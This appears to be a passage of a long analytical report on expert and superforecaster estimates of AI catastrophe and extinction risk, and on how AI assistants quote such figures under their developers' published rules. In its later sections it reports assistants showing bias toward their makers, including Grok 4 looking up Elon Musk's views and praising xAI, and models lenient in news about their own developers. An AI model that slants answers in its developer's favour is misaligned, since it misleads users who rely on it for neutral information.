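Wave 9 also included a question about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such a disaster, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035. For experts, that implies a probability of roughly 31% by 2035 (0.62 × 0.5). They most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

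Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about this smaller event, so their low estimates for extinction don't reflect a general confidence that AI is safe. However, "Experts expect an AI disaster" would be a misleading summary, since a single air crash can kill more than 50 people.

### The disputed scenario question

In LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, the institute described what AI could do by the end of 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid progress. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, when that date came, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. On average, experts answered 23% for rapid progress. The original report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

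Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win. Let *p* be the probability an expert gives to rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would vote "rapid" if it occurred, and *b* the share that would do so if it didn't. The expected share of votes is then

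*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 95% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 15% to see it if it doesn't, should answer 23%. An expert who thinks it has a 35% chance, but expects those shares to be 60% and 3%, should give the same answer. Some panelists probably also misread the question, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so.

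The report's authors defended the question on the grounds that a vote has a definite result, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. The institute can therefore score forecasts of the vote and reward accuracy. They also trust the panel's collective judgment more than any one member's. A stubborn panelist who would call any outcome "rapid" can still predict how the others will vote. One author added that the criticism did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

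These are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't justify presenting the answer as a probability. The institute corrected both the report and its launch post, and the report now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. One critic suggested also asking directly for the probability of rapid progress. Nobody could score the answers objectively, but they would show what the experts believe.

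A separate objection was that even the "slow" scenario describes considerable progress, including AI that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Anyone who expected less had to choose "slow" as the closest match. The authors replied that "best match" allows for this and agreed to include the phrase when reporting the results.

An assistant therefore can't combine the 23% with the figures from Wave 9 to calculate an overall risk of catastrophe. It should also check LEAP's full reports before repeating a summary. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the institute's blog post on Wave 5 left out the nuance of the full report. The company has a commercial interest in how people see superforecasters, but users can compare the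 post with the report.

### LEAP's timelines and Metaculus

In Wave 8 (April and May 2026), panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here meant a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This question also relied on a vote, but asked for a probability directly.

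In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen, with a median date of 2050 if it does. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

"Experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition. The experts put the probability of the condition at about 80%, and the probability of AGI by 2050 if it holds at 50%. Together these imply a probability of about 40% by 2050. The overall probability would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 62.5%. The experts put the conditional probability at 75% by 2065, so a straight line between the two dates gives about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two questions.

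Superforecasters have recently moved closer to the experts on how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists rated its importance on a ten-level scale, on which level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap halved in nine months, perhaps because both groups had seen the same progress in AI.

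Assistants may also quote Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to make them. In 2023, Hadshar cited Metaculus estimates of a 3.99% chance that an AI failure kills more than 10% of people by 2100 and a 1.9% chance that AI causes human extinction by then. Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, so an assistant should look up the latest figures and give their date.

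An up-to-date forecast can still be unreliable. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* reports finding no combined forecast of existential risk that looked reliable, partly because nobody has good data on how well forecasters predict the distant future. Its writer does believe Metaculus or a similar site on most questions.

AI systems now do almost as well as Metaculus' best forecasters on questions that resolve quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. These results don't show that a developer's assistant can make its own estimate of AI risk, because the bots are specialised and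 their results provide no more evidence of skill at forecasting extinction than the superforecasters' results do.

### What short-range accuracy reveals

Combined forecasts have a good record on ordinary questions. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined about a million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. They looked ahead by hours to years, far less than the decades that matter for forecasts of extinction.

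By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. AI had progressed faster than most participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
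| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on every row, but one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably explains most of the four results. Multiplying the four ratios favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, but this treats the results as independent and so probably overstates the evidence. A single row favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

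Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the existing trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat the trend rule either.

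Participants who were most accurate on these questions were not consistently more or less worried about extinction than the others, and the correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. The track record therefore gives an assistant no good reason to favor either extinction estimate, 0.38% or 3%. More evidence will come in 2030, when the next group of questions resolves. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%.

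LEAP's experts have also underestimated AI. In late 2025 they expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them. The forecast was still much too slow, but the jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

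### Forecasts of mathematics and the results of 2026

Mathematics provides a clearer test, because a computer can check a proof. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize problems, and offered $1 million for each. In the 2023 ESPAI, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing problem of this kind by around 2050, and of proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal by the mid-2040s.

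In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that helps describe how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs. The Innovation Insights also covered the result in *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026).

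ESPAI's date was therefore more than 20 years too late. LEAP's experts did better. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The event they considered likely did happen, but much sooner than most of them probably expected. If the yearly chance were constant, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 would imply only about a 6% chance in the first year.

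Forecasters continued to underestimate AI even after the Navier–Stokes result. Williams reports that LEAP's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. A single miss at 10% proves little, but together with the olympiad and benchmark results, it suggests that forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to progress too slowly. Professional mathematicians were surprised too. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

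People disagree about how dangerous the proof suggests AI is. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) notes that some wonder whether it marks the beginning of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, called the Riemann hypothesis the "coal mine canary" for dangerous AI. Williams considers this possible but points out that skill in mathematics may not extend far beyond it and similar subjects, such as programming.

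The forecasters' conditional estimates give some idea of how much their risk estimates should rise if AI progresses faster than they expected. In a survey after the XPT, superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when assuming AGI would arrive by 2070, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who now considers early AGI much more likely should therefore raise their risk estimate, but by a factor of about four at most if the old conditional estimate still holds. It is better for an assistant to report these figures with the 2070 assumption than to add its own correction to 0.38%.

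### Whether extinction probabilities should inform policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who helped with the *International AI Safety Report*, argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physical models. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI, because it has no precedent and no accepted theory predicts it. In their view, the estimates are therefore personal judgments, and expressing them as numbers makes them look more precise than they are.

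They also argue that a good forecasting record can't solve the problem, because it is weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated disasters and none happens. If 1% was correct every time, the chance of seeing no disasters was 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the true probability was 0.1% each time, that chance was about 90%. After 100 questions, the evidence favours the lower figure by only about 2.5 to 1, and nobody has 100 comparable questions about extinction.

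Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly political. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number from a forecaster's private judgment doesn't provide any. They prefer policies that make sense under many different views of the risk.

Karger answers, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, that decision-makers already rely on unstated forecasts. A politician's decision to call a hearing on the dangers of AI, or to ignore the subject, implies a view of how large the risk is. Published estimates give people a common starting point, so they can say whether they are more or less worried and why. Karger compares them with the inflation forecasts that economists have collected since the 1960s. He doesn't claim that the extinction figures are accurate, and he accepts that nobody yet knows how to elicit very low probabilities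 reliably. He also agrees that policymakers find a number much more useful when it comes with an explanation.

This answer is a good reason to publish the estimates, but it doesn't address the objection to relying on them. Economists can learn whose inflation forecasts to trust by comparing them with the actual rate within a year or two, but nobody can check forecasts of extinction by 2100 that soon. An unstated guess is no more reliable than a published one, though, so refusing to use numbers doesn't remove the problem.

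For some decisions, the exact probability hardly matters. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various existential risks, both superforecasters and experts in the XPT gave AI the largest share, even though their estimates of the chance of extinction differed eightfold. In the later discussion project, one sceptic wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance.

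The estimate of extinction risk matters much more when a policy has large costs. With a world population of 8 billion, a measure that cut the risk by a tenth would prevent about 3 million expected deaths if the superforecasters' 0.38% is right, and 24 million if the experts' 3% is right. A government could reasonably accept a cost to prevent 24 million expected deaths that it would reject to prevent 3 million, and it can't yet use the forecasters' record to choose between the estimates.

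## What assistants are told to do and what they do

An assistant that quotes an expert estimate of the chance of extinction from AI has to choose between figures as far apart as the superforecasters' 0.38% and the surveyed researchers' 5%. AI companies' published rules on evidence and disputed questions affect this choice, but none of the rules below names an expert source on AI risk.

### How much weight the rules give to experts

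Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to think and behave in a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Claude is therefore supposed to weigh such bodies' conclusions, as Lackey would recommend, and not adopt them automatically. For example, it could report that the UN Panel expects the risk of losing control of AI to grow significantly, and add that the Panel cites little evidence for this.

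This rule works best for questions such as those on exams, where Anthropic can check Claude's confidence against the right answers, which it can't do for questions about extinction.

Expert opinion has a larger role in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for its models. OpenAI tells them to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources and to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On topics with several perspectives, a model should describe the significant views, give the strongest arguments for each, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". This means adopting expert views on settled questions and reporting them on disputed ones. On most moral questions, the model should give context without taking a stance.

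Widely accepted claims usually have strong evidence behind them, as the shape of the Earth does. Surveys can measure how many people accept an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, but the evidence for any particular estimate remains weak. OpenAI also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. A model would devote most of its answer to reasons for doubt if it went by the XPT's superforecasters, but to reasons for alarm if it went by the attendees of the 2026 summit on existential risks.

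Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can override this default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The assistant complies, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Within the limits of OpenAI's usage policies, a lobbying group could presumably instruct a chatbot to play down or exaggerate AI risk. OpenAI doesn't allow other companies' customisation to introduce such biases in ChatGPT itself.

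OpenAI has revised these rules at least twice since the October 2025 version quoted here, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The August 2026 revision clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This could affect how they answer questions that wrongly assume most AI researchers expect AI to wipe out humanity.

xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, had to correct an unusual kind of deference in July 2025. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Elon Musk, the company's founder, had said. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, and so tried to align itself with the company. In a case described in The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, a question about American immigration policy led Grok to look up Musk's position, while a question about the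 best type of mango did not. On AI risk, the same habit would have given users the opinion of the developer's founder as if it were Grok's own.

xAI then instructed Grok to base its answers on "independent analysis", not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. For contentious topics, it had already told Grok to look for sources that represent "all parties and stakeholders". This suggests weighing, but with no special place for expertise, because the parties to the dispute over AI risk include companies, campaigners and politicians as well as researchers. These instructions are from 2025 and may have changed. Willison also noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for antisemitic posts by Grok was missing from the history of its published instructions, so outsiders can't assume that the published rules are the ones in use.

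### When an assistant should give a number

When someone asks ChatGPT "How dangerous is AI?", it should normally express its own uncertainty in words. OpenAI tells its models not to use percentages for this unless the user or the business asks for them, and suggests phrases such as "I think" and "it might be". But readers often misjudge such phrases, as they did with the IPCC's likelihood terms. The rule covers only the model's own uncertainty, so the model can still write that the median researcher in a survey gave 5%.

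OpenAI also ranks possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The ranking works for the population of Paraguay, one of OpenAI's examples, because a model can look it up. Nobody can tell whether "about 5%" is the right probability of extinction, so the ranking can't show whether giving that answer is better than declining to answer. But a model can be confident and right about what a survey found, which is a reason to report the figure as the survey's finding instead of adopting it as the model's own estimate.

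OpenAI also wants the factual content of an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question, a rule that would be easy to test. The researchers in the 2023 survey would not have met this standard, since their median estimate doubled when the question named loss of control as the cause. Testers could give a model both versions of the question, and could also have the user express fear or scorn first, to see whether the model's estimate changes.

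OpenAI tells its models that if a user presses them on whether AI can be conscious, they should call it a topic of debate and not take a definite position. OpenAI says it believes this reflects the current scientific consensus. A similar default for AI risk could require the model to give the range of expert estimates, but OpenAI would then be choosing which experts to include on a subject where it has much more at stake.

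### What the rules say about the developer's own interests

Anthropic doesn't want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests in deciding how to help users", according to a passage of the constitution that Finke and Casper quote. OpenAI bars its models from pursuing revenue for the company. In one of its examples, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should say that the free plan may be enough. In another, a user asks for a critique of OpenAI, and the model should write it. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also says it aims to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on its products that doesn't benefit the user.

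These rules address sales and criticism more directly than the company's stake in how dangerous the public thinks AI is. A model could refuse to push subscriptions and still give a risk estimate that suits the company. OpenAI's broader ban on having an agenda does apply, because it covers "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". A model that chose between a survey's median and its mean according to which suited OpenAI would break that rule. But OpenAI also lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and tells models to consider its implicit goals when they interpret instructions.

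Two developers have put their own views of AI's danger into official documents. In the constitution it uses to train Claude, Anthropic writes that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history. If Claude tells a user that AI is very dangerous, it may be repeating Anthropic's opinion, either alongside what it has learned from experts or instead of it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has written that "the technology itself is neutral" and that risks arise from its practical application. Taken literally, this leaves out the possibility that a system adopts harmful goals that nobody gave it. Finke and Casper quote the statement from a description of DeepSeek's models and training methods, so the models don't necessarily receive it as an instruction.

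Finke and Casper found nothing from Google or Alibaba about manipulation or conflicts of interest in their models. Meta and DeepSeek had made general statements about reducing bias but hadn't discussed conflicts of interest.

Developers can still influence assistants that are told to rely on outside sources. Finke and Casper mention that xAI's head of engineering confirmed a change to Grok's instructions aimed at sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A developer could exclude an unwelcome survey in the same way, and users probably wouldn't notice unless the developer published the assistant's complete instructions.

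### Federal rules on truth-seeking and neutrality

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

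In December, the director of the Office of Management and Budget issued the guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to put the principles into their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask every vendor for its acceptable use policy, technical summaries of the model, user guides and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask how the vendor instructs the model to respond when information is incomplete or contradictory, and whether the product makes the model cite its sources. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, an agency should be able to end the contract. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on applying the memo.

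Information about the probability of an AI catastrophe is incomplete and contradictory, so a model that told a federal employee only "10%" would fall short of the first principle. But the principle doesn't require the model to cite experts, and it doesn't specify whose views should count. An assistant could comply by reporting several estimates or by weighing them and explaining its doubts.

The neutrality principle gives vendors another reason to attribute claims. The American government opposes the UN Panel, and super PACs are fighting over AI regulation, so an official might see a model that adopts the Panel's warnings as taking sides. A vendor could more easily defend a model that attributes the warnings to the Panel. Vought leaves each agency to decide whether a model complies and sets no test for how well a model must acknowledge uncertainty. The rules don't govern what ordinary users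 see, although a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for the government. The rules lapse in December 2027 unless the Office extends them.

### What models answer when someone asks for a probability

Kauk asked each of the 241 models the survey's question five times at every reasoning setting the model offered. Each model gave a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely cause and an explanation of up to 150 words. The median answer was 10%.

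A user normally asks once, and a single answer is a noisy measure of what a model tends to say. Only 54% of the variation among single answers came from stable differences between models and settings. The rest was variation between repeated runs of the same model at the same setting. Averaging five answers raises the stable share to

5 × 0.54 / (1 + 4 × 0.54) ≈ 0.85,

which is why Kauk analysed averages. Someone who asks two assistants once each and gets 8% and 12% has therefore learned little about how the assistants differ.

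Kauk also used odds ratios to estimate how the answers vary with the model and its settings. An odds ratio of 1.29, for example, raises a probability of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 12.5%.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for the estimate | Odds ratio for the top of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Price ten times higher | 1.29 | 1.49 |
| Chinese developer instead of American | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| Released one year later | 1.06* | 1.21 |
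| No reasoning instead of medium | 1.05* | 0.93 |
| Maximum reasoning instead of medium | 1.07* | 1.14 |

\* Not statistically significant.

A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. If free versions of assistants run on cheaper models, their users may get lower risk estimates than paying customers. More expensive models tend to be more capable, but that doesn't make their higher estimates more accurate, since nobody knows the right answer.

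Extra reasoning barely changed the estimates. This is weak evidence that the estimates were remembered from training rather than worked out afresh. A model that weighed the evidence might be expected to revise its estimate in a consistent direction at least sometimes, but careful reasoning could also confirm a first estimate.

Estimates from newer models vary less. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026, 3.4 among later ones, and 23 among the human researchers. A user who compares assistants' answers will therefore find them increasingly similar, and could mistake this for agreement among experts.

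The models also agreed on the cause. Given four options, they chose loss of control in 88% of answers and competitive pressure in 10%, and almost never chose malicious use or failures within organisations. An assistant that mentioned only loss of control would draw the user's attention to the danger for which the *International AI Safety Report* found the evidence insufficient, and away from misuse, which is better documented. However, the question was about extinction, and the best-documented harms are far smaller.

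Kauk's results don't show how much the models defer to experts. If the models had adopted the survey's median for this question, their answers should have clustered around 5%. But some models may have repeated the 10% from the survey's loss-of-control question. The 18% of explanations that mentioned experts or surveys include those that used such words only in passing. Kauk didn't report whether the models quoted the surveys correctly. The replies are public, so another researcher could check this without running a new experiment.

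### Whether models follow the rules about their own developers

Several groups have begun to compare models' behaviour with what their developers promise. *SpecEval* (2025), for example, measures how well models conform to their developers' published specifications. OpenAI says that the models in its products don't yet fully reflect its rules.

Finke and Casper's experiment on news stories partly tests the rules against favouring the developer. All four companies whose models were more lenient towards their own makers had published statements about bias or neutrality. The models from Google and Alibaba, for which the researchers found no statement on conflicts of interest, showed no such effect. Seven companies are too few to conclude that written rules are useless. The result for Alibaba is also weak, because at most 12 of the 206 stories were about it.

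In one case, a user gave Grok 4.3 a blog post about Grok's habit of consulting Musk's opinions and asked whether to change how they dealt with xAI. Grok said no changes were needed and praised the company's transparency and speed. Finke and Casper picked this answer because it was unusually favourable, and the model had been prompted to take a single position without hedging. Most of the favouritism they measured was too slight to notice in one conversation and took thousands of answers to detect. A bias that moved a risk estimate from 10% to 8% would be just as hard for a user to notice.

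Betley and colleagues tested a forecast closer to AI risk, the probability that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2035. They showed each model a post that tagged one of six AI companies or none, and collected 21,000 answers per model across plain, formal and casual wordings. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same probability whether or not the post tagged OpenAI. This is reassuring, but a model that is neutral about when AGI will arrive could still be biased about how dangerous it will be.

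### How accurately assistants report their sources

Even an assistant instructed to defer can get the source wrong. In a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31%.

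Developers have since replaced those models, and questions about a published survey differ from questions about daily news because a survey's median stays the same and appears on many websites. But the AI surveys have similar names and questions, so a model may give a figure such as "5%" for the wrong year or outcome.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the texts supported, even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three of them did so in 26% to 73% of cases. An assistant makes the same kind of mistake with a survey if it turns "half of the 1,321 researchers who answered gave 5% or less" into "AI researchers believe the risk is 5%". The 5% figure is correct, but the second sentence implies an agreement that the survey didn't show.

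Testers can also check whether assistants agree with the scientific consensus, but this works much better for climate change than for AI risk. They can mark an assistant wrong if it denies that people are warming the planet. There is no consensus figure for the probability of an AI catastrophe, so on that question they can only check whether the assistant describes the experts' estimates and disagreements correctly.

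### Why a model gives the answer it does

These studies record what models write, but they don't establish what caused an answer. Even a model's own explanation may not describe what produced its number. Finke and Casper consider three possible causes of the favouritism they found. Developers may have trained it deliberately or by accident, or the models may have developed a goal that nobody intended. A user would see the same answer in each case, but the remedy would differ.

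Test results also depend on whether the model can search the web. Kauk's models had no web access, but an assistant with a search tool might find the 2023 survey and quote it, or find a news article that misreports it.

None of these studies isolates deference, but an experiment could do so by changing what the experts say. Researchers would tell some copies of a model that a new survey found a median of 5% and others that it found 20%, and then ask each for its own estimate. In the weighting formula, the weight *w* that the model gives to the survey is the change in its answer divided by the change in the survey's figure. If the answer rose from 9% to 12%, the weight would be

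(12 − 9) / (20 − 5) = 0.2.

The researchers would also have to attribute the same figures to an anonymous blog post in some trials. If the answer moved just as far, the model would be reacting to any number it was given, regardless of the source. They could then repeat the trials with the figures attributed to the model's developer. Models may recognise a false figure for a survey they already know, so an invented survey would work better than an altered real one.

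## One question answered from all the sources

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "How likely is AI to wipe out humanity?" Medians from the surveys and forecasting panels range from 0.38% to 25%, and the two synthesis reports give no figure. Experts do disagree, but much of this spread arises because they were asked about different events.

| Source | Figure | Event | Who answered | Date | Main weakness |
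|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI | 5% | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no end date | 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | 85% of those invited didn't reply, and a newer ESPAI exists |
| XPT | 0.38% and 3% | AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | Superforecasters (0.38%) and 29 AI experts (3%) | June to October 2022 | Few AI experts, and very old |
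| LEAP, Wave 9 | 2% and 10% | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy | May to June 2026 | Each figure assumes slow (2%) or rapid (10%) AI progress |
| Survey of AI safety leaders | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Attendees were already worried, and the question wasn't about AI |
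| *International AI Safety Report* | None | Loss of control | About 30 writers, with over 100 contributors | February 2026 | Predates the attack on Hugging Face |
| UN Panel | None | "Catastrophic outcomes", undefined | 40 members | July 2026 | Doesn't define how likely "may" is |

"Wipe out humanity" most naturally means that everyone dies, and only the XPT collected forecasts of that separately from disempowerment. The XPT is also the oldest source. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. An assistant therefore has to choose between using these forecasts and using newer estimates that answer a different question from the user's.

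The XPT medians are also less precise than they look. Grace and colleagues quote 95% intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts, so another 29 AI experts could easily have produced a median of 1% or 8%. Such intervals come from drawing many new samples from the actual answers and recalculating the median each time. They measure how much the median might change with a different group of similar people, not how far the whole group might be from the truth.

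The *International AI Safety Report* includes some probability forecasts, so its lack of a figure for loss of control doesn't reflect a general rule against reporting them. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study on whether AI progress could soon speed up enough to compress six years of advances into two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20% and superforecasters 8%.

### Why the figures cannot be averaged

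The six percentages in the table average 7.6%. Without the survey of safety leaders, the average is 4.1%. Neither average is the probability of any one event, because the percentages are for a mixture of outcomes: extinction, disempowerment and mass death.

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing forecasts of different events. The XPT's AI experts gave 3% for extinction and 12% for the death of over 10% of humanity. If LEAP's experts also thought extinction was a quarter as likely as the broader event, their 2% and 10% for the broader event would correspond to 0.5% and 2.5% for extinction. This conversion is rough, since it divides one median by another and applies one group's ratio to a different group. But it suggests that someone who quotes LEAP's 10% may be no more worried than someone who quotes the XPT's 3%.

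ESPAI's 5% can't be converted in this way because ESPAI and LEAP define catastrophe differently. If AI took permanent control but left everyone alive, that would be a catastrophe only under ESPAI's definition. A pandemic that AI helped cause, and that killed a billion people before humanity recovered, would be one only under LEAP's.

The safety leaders didn't agree on what the question meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and some of that variation must come from these different readings.

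"Catastrophe" is an even looser term. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that the survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks counted as a catastrophe any event that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. LEAP's threshold is 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people.

Similar numbers can also create a false impression of agreement. ESPAI's median is 5%, LEAP's experts gave 5% for a catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and the XPT's 15 general experts on existential risk gave 4.75% for extinction by 2100. These are estimates of three different things, so it would be misleading for an assistant to write that "three groups of experts have arrived at about 5%".

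News articles often add estimates from famous people. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". The article describes Dario Amodei's 10% to 25% as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", whereas Nolan described the same range as the chance of AI destroying humanity.

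Journalists tend to quote people who are prominent or hold striking views, so the estimates they quote don't represent any wider group. AI company leaders' statements can be especially unrepresentative. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

### How independent the sources are

The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN Panel are the most closely connected. Bengio has a leading role in both. Two other UN Panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers for the 2026 Report, and the UN nominated a member of the Report's Expert Advisory Panel.

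The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the Report, for example, for the claim that, without independent testing, assurance about AI safety largely depends on developers' goodwill. An assistant that cited both documents for this claim would be citing one source twice. Counting references would exaggerate the evidence further, because the Panel lists the 2026 Report under two reference numbers.

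If the errors in the two documents had a correlation of 0.6, which is only a guess, together they would provide as much evidence as 1.25 independent sources (2/1.6).

Both documents draw on the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT and runs LEAP. Bengio and colleagues use one of the institute's surveys for a forecast that AI will consume 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030. The Panel uses another of the institute's studies for its forecast of American productivity. These forecasts are about energy and the economy, so they don't support any estimate of extinction.

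Several people have worked on more than one source:

- Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg are co-authors of both the XPT report and the main LEAP paper.
- Rose Hadshar is a co-author of the XPT report and helped write the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*.
- Stephen Thomas is a co-author of the ESPAI paper and apparently also of the XPT report, which lists an "S. Thomas".
- Jan Brauner, one of ESPAI's two senior authors, wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks with Bengio, Hinton and others.

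The surveys and panels also share a funder, Open Philanthropy. It helped pay for ESPAI and has made large grants to the Forecasting Research Institute and to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the summit where the safety leaders answered their survey. The synthesis reports have other funders. The UK government hosts part of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, and the UN Panel lists the Omidyar Network Fund and the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain as donors.

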